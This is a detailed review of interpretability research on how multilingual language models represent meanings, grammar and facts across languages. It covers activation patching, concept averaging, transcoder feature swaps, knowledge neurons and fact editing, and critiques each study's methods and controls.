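Issam and colleagues also removed two equally sized groups of grammar units. The localizer had selected the first group both with and without a prime, and the second only with a prime. Removing the first group lowered accuracy by more than twice as much, which they interpret as evidence that shared structures protect English from interference. But they selected both groups using English test sentences, varying only whether a translation came first. They did not select units on German sentences and then remove them while testing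 English, so the experiment can't show that the two languages use the same grammar units.

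## Patching word meanings from one language into another

In the grammar experiments, researchers had to choose which units to intervene on, so their findings about sharing across languages depend on that choice. For word meanings, researchers can avoid choosing units by copying the whole residual stream at one token position from one prompt into another. If the model then expresses the copied meaning in a language that the source prompt did not contain, at least part of the copied vector must work across languages.

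### English words in the middle layers

These experiments grew out of an observation in *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), who applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The logit lens converts the vectors of intermediate layers into token scores. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then asks for the Chinese for *fleur*. At every layer, the researchers compared the probability of the Chinese word with that of the English word "flower".

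Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability overtook it only near the end, rising steeply in the last five layers. The order was the same when the model had to fill in a missing word, and when the output was German, French or Russian. The one exception was a task in which the model repeated a Chinese word.

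The lens can make LLaMA-2 appear to translate into English first even if it doesn't. The lens scores a token by taking the inner product of the vector with that token's output weights. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for the concept of a flower. Let the output weights be (−0.6, 0.8) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6) for the Chinese word. The vector (0, 5) contains the concept and has no language component, yet "flower" scores 4 and the Chinese word only 3. If a later layer adds 5 to the language coordinate, the score for "flower" falls to 1 and the score for the Chinese word rises to 7.

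This simplifies the explanation that Wendler and colleagues prefer. They also found that in the middle layers most of the vector lies in directions that hardly affect the token scores, so the lens doesn't detect it. They propose that these layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. But the lens, like a probe, can't show whether later layers use the part that looks English.

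### Changing the language before the concept

Dumas and colleagues tested this idea by intervening. They write a concept in capitals to distinguish it from the words for it, so "book", *Buch* and *libro* all express BOOK. In their main example, the source prompt asks for BOOK to be translated from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for LEMON to be translated from French into Chinese. Both prompts begin with five worked examples and end with an opening quotation mark, after which the model writes its answer. They copied the vector at this quotation mark from the source run into the target run of LLaMA-2 7B, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts:

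| Layer patched | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | the Chinese word for "lemon" | target | target |
| 12 to about 16 | *limone* | target | source |
| about 17 to 31 | *libro* | source | source |

Patching an early layer changes nothing, because the vector at the quotation mark does not yet contain anything specific to the translation. Dumas and colleagues checked this with source prompts whose examples used random words in random languages, which left no task to infer. Copying from these prompts also did no harm up to layer 11. By layer 12, the vector determines that the answer should be in Italian, but the model has not yet brought in the word to be translated. It therefore still finds LEMON in the target prompt and writes it in Italian. From about layer 17, the vector also contains the concept.

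The middle stage was less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the two steps seem to overlap more. The order of the steps also depends on the task, since another group found the reverse order in factual recall.

Dumas and colleagues describe two hypotheses that fit the table, so it doesn't yet show that the concept is independent of language. If concept and language are *independent*, the model has one representation of LEMON for all languages and combines it with a separate representation of the output language. If they are *entangled*, the model represents the French word for "lemon", and a mechanism specific to French and Chinese converts it into the Chinese word.

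### Averaging a concept over several languages

To distinguish the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues needed the model to produce BOOK in Chinese, which never happened in the first experiment. They therefore patched the last token of the word being translated, from a chosen layer onward, as Saji and colleagues later did with romanized words. The model processed BOOK in place of the target prompt's LEMON, but still took the output language from the rest of the prompt. It gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" whenever the patch began at layer 15 or earlier.

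Both hypotheses predict this result, but they differ on what should happen if the patch is an average over several languages. Under independence, the vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a sum $z_C + z_{\ell_i}$, and the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i} .$$

The average preserves the concept at full strength and blurs only the language. Dumas and colleagues argue that if concept and language were entangled, the average would be a mixture of German, Dutch and Russian words that no translation mechanism could use.

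The researchers averaged over five source prompts, each with a different input and output language, and the probability of the right Chinese word went up. It also went up in the other models they tested, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five prompts with different examples but the same two languages did not raise the probability, so the benefit comes from combining languages.

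The result favours independence, but a model with separate representations could pass the same test. Suppose German *Buch* is the vector (1, 0), Dutch *boek* is (0, 1), and a later layer gives the Chinese word a score equal to the sum of the two coordinates. Each word alone gives a score of 1, and so does their average, (0.5, 0.5). The languages share nothing before the output, but averaging does no harm because each contributes half of the score. If the later layer instead ignored coordinates below 0.6, the average would give zero. The test therefore excludes separate representations only to the extent that the later layers respond nonlinearly, and nobody measured that here.

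The increase has other possible explanations. One of the five source prompts contained the Chinese word for the source concept, and the model had to write in Chinese, so that prompt could have helped it copy the word instead of translating a concept. Averaging could also resolve ambiguity, because when a word has two meanings in one language, its translations often have only one of them. And if the model converted every word into English internally, all five vectors would contain the English word and the average would work just as well.

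A second task avoids the problem of the Chinese source word. Dumas and colleagues gave the model a prompt that lists words with their definitions, replaced the last word's vectors with an averaged concept, and let the model write the definition. They used a separate model that compares sentence meanings to score how similar the result was to dictionary definitions. The definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when it saw the word itself. When the definitions were in English or French, none of the source prompts contained that language. Vectors from translation prompts worked about as well as those from definition prompts, so they are not specific to translation.

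Dumas and colleagues tested simple concepts from a list of 200 words that are easy to picture. They did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### When shared meanings appear during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved during its training. They used 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, from a set of human translations. Unlike Dumas and colleagues, who looked at the probability of the first token, they required the model to write the whole word. They also kept the target prompt's two languages out of the average. For example, if the target prompt translates from French into English and the source concept is CURTAIN, the settings are:

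| Setting | Where the vectors for CURTAIN come from |
|---|---|
| Other languages | the average of 42 prompts, one for each ordered pair of seven other languages |
| English copying | a prompt that repeats the English word |
| Same languages | a prompt that translates *rideau* from French into English |
| No patch | none: the model just translates *rideau* |

At checkpoints throughout training, patching from other languages was at least as accurate as ordinary translation for most language pairs. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept spaces arise early. The first checkpoint came after only about 48 billion of the model's 4 trillion training tokens. However, matching ordinary translation is weak evidence for shared concepts when the model can barely translate, and many of its earliest outputs were gibberish.

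The comparison with English copying is a better argument for early sharing. If the model first built separate concepts for each language and merged them later, vectors from English should have worked well long before the average of other languages did. For English output, the English vectors did only slightly better at first. For Chinese and Russian output, the average did as well as English copying or better. Patching with vectors from the same two languages was never much better than ordinary translation and sometimes worse, so replacing the vectors does not by itself improve the answers.

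The larger Apertus 8B, trained on more than 1,800 languages, already passed the test at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is English apart from text the filters missed, copying generally worked better for English than for other languages on average, and the average for those languages improved only gradually. Both results fit the idea that multilingual training text causes the sharing across languages.

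Within EuroLLM, the evidence on training data is less clear. Patching helped most when the output was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, which is also how the three languages rank in the training data. But there are only three output languages, and Russian nouns have many forms, which makes an exact match harder. Exact matches also increased in the last tenth of training, when the training data began to include texts translated between many languages rather than mainly to and from English. The share of high-quality text nearly quadrupled at the same time, so the new translations may not be the cause.

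Native speakers then checked the patched outputs by hand, covering all concepts for English and Chinese and 111 for Russian. Among the errors, outputs that were partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt", outnumbered those that were entirely wrong. The check also showed that some of the apparent gains have little to do with better translation:

- French *avocat* means both "attorney" and "avocado". Without a patch the model could answer "avocado", and with one it gave the expected "attorney".
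- Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".
- Without a patch, the model copied French *tour* into English unchanged. With one, it wrote "tower".

In the first two cases, the model had given a correct translation the dataset did not accept. Averaging removed the ambiguity because the other languages have different words for the two senses. In the third case, the patch stopped the model from copying a word that exists in both languages. Körner and colleagues give examples of these shifts but don't count them, so it is unclear how much of the gain the shifts explain. Such shifts probably also contributed to the increase that Dumas and colleagues found. An average that favors the sense common to several languages is still evidence of shared meaning, but it doesn't show that the model translates the concept better.

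### Similar meanings in separately trained models

Languages might also end up with similar representations because they describe the same world, whether or not one model learns them together. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with small models that had each learned a single language. They ran about 4,000 translated sentence pairs through an English model and, for example, a German one, which gives two matrices of sentence vectors, $X$ and $Y$. They then looked for the rotation $W$ that brings them closest together:

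$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 .$$

A rotation, which here may include a reflection, preserves all lengths and angles, so it can line up two arrangements only if they already have a similar shape.

Zhou and colleagues used this rotation to patch facts about capitals. For example, they rotated the English vector for "France" and used it to replace the German model's vector for a different country in a German prompt. Such patches made the new country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the vector came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. Across five target languages, the success rate ranged from 66% to 85%. They call this flipping the prediction, but they count any increase in the new capital's probability, even if another answer remains more likely.

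Without the rotation, the English vectors did worse than random ones. Two separate models therefore arrange meanings in similar ways but along different directions. In the experiments on multilingual models, vectors copied from one language into another worked without rotation. Training one model on many languages seems to make the languages share directions, in addition to the similar arrangement of meanings that would exist anyway.

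### Opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers intervened on only part of the vector at a time. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from features. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers divided this task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language, found a group of features for each, and swapped the groups one at a time.

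To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then wrote a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To change the operand, they replaced the features for size on the word "small" with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the features that detect the language of the text changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

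These swaps give more direct evidence of independence than the averaging test, because each changes one part of the task and leaves the others intact. Features found in English worked on French and Chinese prompts without any averaging. But the answer changed only when the synonym features were about four times as active as they are on a real synonym prompt, and the researchers set them to six times that level. At such strengths, the features can control the answer even if the model normally relies on other components as well. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three computations.

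The researchers also compared the features that were active on paragraphs and on their translations. The languages shared the most features in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for pairs that do not share an alphabet (English and Chinese, French and Chinese). This comparison covers many more texts than the swaps, but it involves no intervention.

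Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, applied the same kind of analysis to models they trained on different mixtures of languages. They also found very similar features across languages, with language-specific processing appearing in the later layers.

### From single nouns to sentences

A noun like "lemon" has a translation in most languages, and its meaning can fit into the vector at one token. The meaning of a sentence also depends on how its words relate. Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended patching to sentences in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but poorly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They then copied the vector at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one.

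Such a patch might help only by making the model translate into English, so the experiment compared it with the vector from a different sentence and with the average vector over many sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the choice of sentence made almost no difference up to layer 16. At layer 17, the vector from the same sentence improved the translation by 1.79 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, while one from another sentence made it worse by 2.35 points. By that layer, the vector must contain information about the particular sentence.

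A gain of 1.79 points is small, however, and the experiment replaced only one vector. The model could still attend to the Kashmiri sentence at every later step. The result therefore doesn't show that the meaning of a whole sentence has the same form in Hindi and Kashmiri.

Qian and Scherrer found a much larger effect on multiple-choice questions about a passage that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the vector from the correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a vector from another question gave about 25%, the level of guessing. But the answers are the letters A to D in every language. The vector at layer 17 may already contain the chosen letter, and copying a letter doesn't require the languages to share any representation of the passage.

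### English as an internal language

Qian and Scherrer also copied vectors between prompts with different output languages. When the source prompt asked for English, the output switched to English if they patched at layer 15 or 16, one or two layers before the content of the sentence had any effect. For most other output languages, the switch required a patch at layers 22 to 24. The output rarely switched between closely related languages. Vectors from prompts asking for Swedish turned at most 12% of Norwegian translations into Swedish. In Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the output also switched to English at earlier layers than to other languages.

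They interpret this as a default English signal that appears before the content. This fits what Wendler and colleagues observed with the logit lens, but every source prompt in this test specified English. The patch therefore shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for another language, but not that a model asked for Norwegian goes through English first.

Anthropic researchers conclude from experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku that the model's representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese one, which relied more on language-specific features. An English default would produce English words in the logit lens even if no layer translated anything into English.

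How strongly a model favours English seems to depend on its training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites a comparison from *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, by Schut and colleagues, in which intermediate layers activated English about 50% of the time in Aya-23, whose training data is more balanced, and about 70% of the time in Gemma-2-27B. Harrasse and colleagues found the same shared structure in models they trained without any English, so a shared space can form without it. A model trained mostly on English could still use English as its common form, and the averaging test would not reveal this.

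The EuroLLM results count somewhat against the possibility that the model's shared concepts are really English words. If they were, vectors from English should have been the best source for Chinese and Russian output, but they were not. The comparison is slightly unfair to English, though, because the other languages benefited from averaging over 42 prompts, which also helps with ambiguous words.

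### Finding the meaning within the vector

Copying a whole vector avoids having to choose neurons, but the experiment then can't show which neurons matter. In LLaMA-2 7B, the vector has 4,096 coordinates, and the averaging test replaces it at up to 32 layers. Along with the concept, the patch may copy the word's part of speech, its frequency and anything else the model represents at that position. Many neurons in the earlier layers could have contributed to the vector.

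*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) identifies 92 directions in a 4,096-dimensional vector that differ between prompts with different output languages. Patching only these directions recovered 40.5% of the model's performance on a word-translation task. When these directions were swapped between prompts for two output languages, the model switched to the new language in about two thirds of cases, while swapping the rest of the vector never had that effect.

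Changing sparse-autoencoder features has been less successful at this. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments on Gemma, copying the whole vector or adding an average difference put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English, but changing the features associated with the two languages left only 0% to 5% in English. The steering experiments in which one feature was enough to change the output language seem to contradict this result, but they usually intervened at every token, while Qian and Scherrer changed a single position in the prompt.

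*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies cases in which a model switches language by mistake, and identifies small groups of neurons that help it keep to the intended one. It describes keeping to the intended language as a process that is separate from the representation of meaning but interacts with it.

Of these interventions, the swap of "small" for "hot" in Claude 3.5 Haiku targets a word's meaning most precisely, but it used features, each of which can draw on many neurons. To find neurons for BOOK, researchers could repeat the test of Dumas and colleagues but copy only the contributions of a chosen set of neurons at the word's position. If the model still wrote the Chinese word for "book", those neurons would be enough to carry the concept across languages. Researchers could then test whether the model needs those neurons by setting them to their average values on other words,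 in ordinary prompts in several languages.

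## Interventions on factual knowledge in several languages

A model may learn from English text that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and later have to complete the same statement in Korean. An intervention that removes the fact on English prompts should also remove it on Korean ones if the model stores the fact once, in a form every language can use, but not if it stores a separate copy for each language. Multilingual models often answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. This is consistent with both kinds of storage, because a model with a single copy could fail to retrieve it when prompted in Korean.

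### Knowledge neurons

The method behind most of these experiments comes from work on English. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that BERT uses to complete prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They tested 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings for each relation, and gave each of the model's 36,864 neurons an *attribution score*:

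$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $v$. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to $\bar w$. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. The exact integral is $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, so the score as defined is the neuron's zero-ablation effect. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.5 normally and 0.4 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.1.

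For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. They then kept only those that passed in more than 70% of the wordings, since a neuron that responds to a particular word should drop out when the wording changes. They adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average. The overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore reflects this adjustment and doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in four neurons. The overlaps are more informative. On average, two facts shared 1.23 of these *knowledge neurons* if they had the same relation, and only 0.09 if they had different relations.

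Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, for example from 0.50 to about 0.36. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Either change to neurons chosen for high activation altered it by less than 2%. The drop after zeroing is largely a result of the selection method, which picks neurons whose removal lowers this probability. The rise after doubling is better evidence, because the score used to select the neurons covers only activations between zero and the normal value.

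Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights of about four knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But after such an edit, any neuron active on the prompt would push the model towards the new word, whatever it contributed before. A fairer control would edit neurons that are as active on the prompt as the knowledge neurons.

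Erasing whole relations gives some evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation. Setting the output weights of 20 neurons for a relation to zero raised perplexity by 37% to 141% on that relation and by 1% to 10% on the others. The experiment covered only four relations, and no random control was reported.

### Looking for neurons that several languages share

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied a modified version of the method to English and Chinese in multilingual BERT and mGPT, which predicts text from left to right. They found the knowledge neurons for a fact in each language and called those that appeared in both languages language-independent knowledge neurons. For example, if neurons 1 to 4 pass the threshold in English and neurons 3 to 5 pass in Chinese, neurons 3 and 4 are language-independent.

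They set the neurons to zero in one test and doubled their activity in another. In each test they divided the change in probability for the fact by the change for a random fact of a different type, then added the two ratios. A score of 2 therefore means that the intervention affected the fact no more than an unrelated one:

| Neurons changed | English, mBERT | English, mGPT | Chinese, mBERT | Chinese, mGPT |
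|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found in one language, tested in the other | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Both languages' neurons, one set after the other | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The shared neurons have a large and fairly specific effect on Chinese, but their effect on English is hardly specific. Chen and colleagues warn that editing the two languages one after the other can work worse than editing the shared neurons. It does for Chinese, but it works much better for English.

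The middle row doesn't establish that each language has its own copy of a fact, even though neurons found in one language have little specific effect in the other. The set for one language should include the shared neurons, which do affect Chinese facts. Its low score probably means that the additional neurons also changed the unrelated facts. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how far the fact itself changed. There was also no random control.

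Taking the intersection becomes stricter with every language added, because a neuron drops out if it misses the threshold in one of them. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, therefore combined the languages in one score. They studied 7,849 facts in English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, using multilingual BERT, mGPT, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. Within each language, a neuron scores well if its attribution is high on average and varies little between wordings. They then rescale these scores and combine them across languages in the same way:

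$$S = \beta_1\,\text{mean}_k(\bar s_k) - \beta_2\,\text{sd}_k(\bar s_k),$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the neuron's rescaled score in language $k$, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights that they choose.

The paper's rescaling formula would defeat the purpose of the rescaling. It sets a neuron's lowest score across the languages to 0 and its highest to 1. With three languages, scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 would become 0, 0 and 1, and so would scores of 0, 0 and 0.01. A neuron that is important in every language would therefore get the same final score as one that is important in none. The summary of the algorithm mentions normalising "for each language", so the formula may be a misprint.

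Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, more consistently than with the intersection method. In a few cases, random neurons had a larger effect than either.

Cao and colleagues then tested directly whether an edit carries over. They replaced facts with the same kind of edit to the output weights as Dai and colleagues, using the word vector of the new answer in English, and questioned the edited model in all seven languages. These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B, in percent:

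| Neurons edited | New answer, English | New answer, French | New answer, Chinese | New answer, Korean | Unrelated answers unchanged, average of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 33.2 | 7.8 |
| Intersection method | 50.4 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 10.6 |
| Combined score | 82.3 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 82.2 | 11.9 |

Although an English edit appears to carry over perfectly to Korean, it also changed about 88% of the answers to unrelated questions (last column). Editing random neurons produced the new answer in 61% of English cases, whereas the smaller edit to random neurons in BERT never did. The edit seems so large that it pushes the model towards the new answer whatever the question, which would produce high success rates in every language even if the original fact were still in place. Cao and colleagues attribute the damage to a low threshold, which selects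 many neurons. Counting how often the edited model gives the new answer to unrelated questions would show how much of the success comes from this general push.

The choice of neurons matters. Averaged over the seven languages, the combined score is 18 to 26 points higher than with random selection, depending on the model, and there is slightly less damage to other answers. In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues erased facts instead of replacing them. For three of the four models, the intersection method's average success rate is the same to two decimal places in both experiments, even though the rates for individual languages all differ. This would be a remarkable coincidence, and it makes the results harder to rely on.

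The researchers also doubled the activity of the selected neurons on questions that a model had answered wrongly in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese or Korean. LLaMA-3 then answered up to 45% of the Finnish questions about one relation correctly. But the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the neurons, because the attribution score measures a neuron's effect on that answer. The gain shows that these neurons can favour the right word, which the selection method already nearly guarantees.

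### Separate, shared and transferred facts

A search for only shared neurons can't show how many facts are stored separately for different languages. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) compared the neurons for each fact that multilingual BERT got right in 30 languages. They used Antverg and Belinkov's probe-free ranking to find the 50 neurons whose activity on a fact differed most from their activity on other facts with the same relation.

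On average, two languages shared about 19 of these 50 neurons for the same fact, and English and Chinese shared about 17. The pattern varied a lot between facts. For the city where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German had similar active neurons, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba call a fact "language-independent" if each language has its own representation of it, while Chen and colleagues use the term to mean the opposite.

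The researchers divided the facts with similar neurons across languages into two groups. A *shared* fact appears in the training text of each language, so the model could have learned it separately in each and aligned the copies later. A *transferred* fact is missing from one language's text, so the model must have learned it from another. To classify each fact, they searched multilingual BERT's training text, the Wikipedia of each language, for passages that mention both the subject and the answer.

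Many of the facts that were missing from a language's Wikipedia were easy to guess. The owner of Sega Sports R&D is Sega, and a Korean name suggests that a person's native language is Korean. Removing such cases left a few facts in languages such as Albanian, Slovenian and Galician, including that the series *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. Even these may not have been missing, because the search left out tables and lists and matched only exact strings, so it could miss a name with a case ending. The study suggests that facts transfer between languages in this model, but only to a limited extent.

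Multilingual BERT completed 16.9% of the Italian prompts correctly and only 1.3% of the Japanese ones, but 15.3% in both languages when the answer was a single token. The model has trouble producing multi-token answers in Japanese, so accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of how many facts it stores in each language.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba did not intervene on any neurons, so they don't show that the model uses the same neurons for a fact in two languages. Some of the overlap in active neurons also seems to come from shared spelling. Similar sets of neurons were active in English and Chinese for facts about what Google developed, and the answer "Google" is the same token in both languages.

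### Whether an edit reveals where a fact is stored

Researchers often edit the neurons they have found in order to confirm that they found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", which in this case lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The next step restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers:

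$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}} .$$

If restoring them brings the probability back to 0.462, the effect is 0.5.

They then used ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work best at the layers with large tracing effects. Over 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

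A ceiling effect partly explains this. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and with tasks such as erasing a fact. There, the layer alone explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

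Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply, so finding where a model stores a fact and finding where to change it are different problems. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. A successful edit to a knowledge neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron stored the fact before the edit. The experiment concerns whole layers rather than neurons, and it doesn't challenge the results of zeroing and doubling.

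Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, dispute the idea that these neurons store knowledge. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to English grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural determiners "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less probable before plural nouns, although they had not used these words to find it.

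This looks like a neuron for grammatical number, but zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that occurs more often with plural nouns but isn't grammatically restricted to them (English allows "scattered rioting"). Zeroing the neurons rarely changed which form BERT preferred. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the determiner task and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related tasks. Niu and colleagues cite a similar weakness in edits to knowledge neurons for facts, which succeeded in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases in tests by Yao and colleagues.

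ROME succeeds almost every time on the edited prompt, so they tested it in a different way. If a model has really learned something new, it should also apply it when the question is reversed or uses a synonym:

- After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".
- After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

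They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which link particular words to one another, and that a model's knowledge also depends on attention and the rest of the network.

Defenders of knowledge neurons can explain the weak effects. Dai and colleagues presented their edits as a proof of concept and expected that some relations would require changing more neurons. Chen and colleagues found pairs of neurons in which removing either one hardly affects a fact but removing both does. If a fact has such backups, zeroing one neuron will often leave the answer unchanged even though that neuron holds part of the fact. These pairs also occur in English-only models, so the backups aren't just copies for different languages. Cao and colleagues keep the idea of knowledge neurons and blame unreliable localisation on using a single wording per fact.

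None of this addresses the failures with reversed questions and synonyms. The failure with reversed questions is the weaker objection, because a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so editing one would leave the other unchanged. The failure with synonyms is more serious, especially for claims about several languages. If an edit for "toothache" doesn't affect "tooth pain", there is little reason to expect it to affect the French *mal de dents*. The parallel with grammar is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method adjusts its threshold until it selects between two and five neurons, whatever the target.

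*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) selects Chen and colleagues' method as the most precise way to locate knowledge neurons, but argues that features are better suited than neurons to analysing how models represent facts.

### Recalling a fact from a question in another language

Researchers have also used patching to study how models recall facts. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copied the residual stream at the last token of an English prompt into prompts in other languages. They studied XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. Unlike the other two, mT5 reads the prompt with one network and writes with another. They used only facts that the model had right in the language concerned. Their examples illustrate what the copied vector contains at successive stages in XGLM and EuroLLM:

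| Source prompt | Target prompt | Answer after patching | Taken from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital is | *El idioma oficial de Francia es* ("The official language of France is") | *París* | the relation |
| France's capital is | *La capital de Alemania es* ("The capital of Germany is") | Berlin | the relation and the language |
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Paris | the answer |

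In the first row, the vector already specifies that the answer should be a capital, but the model still answers in Spanish. A few layers later, the vector also specifies English as the output language but does not yet contain the answer, so the model retrieves the capital of the country in the Spanish prompt and outputs it in English. In the last stage, the vector contains the answer itself, and the target prompt no longer affects the output. In mT5, the relation and the language appear in the vector at about the same layers.

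Fierro and colleagues contrast this with the translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues, where the output language came before the concept. The two results conflict less than the contrast suggests, because the language comes before the answer in both. The relation "capital of" comes even earlier, but its counterpart in translation is the instruction to translate, not the word being translated.

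The second row bears most directly on how the model stores facts. A request that the model built from English words works on a representation of Germany that it built from a Spanish sentence, so the model must represent countries and relations in compatible forms in the two languages. It could still use different neurons to recall a fact in each language. For example, one set might add Berlin to the representation of "Germany" and another to that of *Alemania*, both in the same format. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove neurons found with English prompts and test the same facts in Spanish, with unrelated Spanish facts as a control. Source prompts in other languages would also help, since these experiments used only English ones.

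The late layers also work differently across languages. In English, attention mostly brings in the answer, as earlier studies of English models found. In most other languages, the late feed-forward layers of XGLM and EuroLLM often produce it themselves. Fierro and colleagues therefore recommend that editing methods change these layers as well as the early ones.

If a model already stores facts in a form shared across languages, it should be possible to improve its recall in other languages without teaching it anything new. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered only 21.3% of the prompts correctly. Using the logit lens, they found that in 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer was the top candidate around layer 21, but the model did not then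 give it in the right language. In the remaining failures, the English answer never ranked first.

Translation ability alone doesn't explain why the model often finds the English answer but then gives a wrong final answer. When asked to translate the answers directly, it got 56.1% right. The intervention therefore added a vector to the residual stream at the last token in layer 21. This vector was the average residual stream over translation prompts minus the average over factual prompts. Among cases where the model had found the English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

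Lu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls facts in English and translates them, but uses its translation machinery too little. A simpler possible explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to write in the language of the question. The steering experiments used similar averages to change the output language, and such a change would also help most where English and the target language use different scripts. Comparing the vector with one that sets only the output language would distinguish the two explanations.

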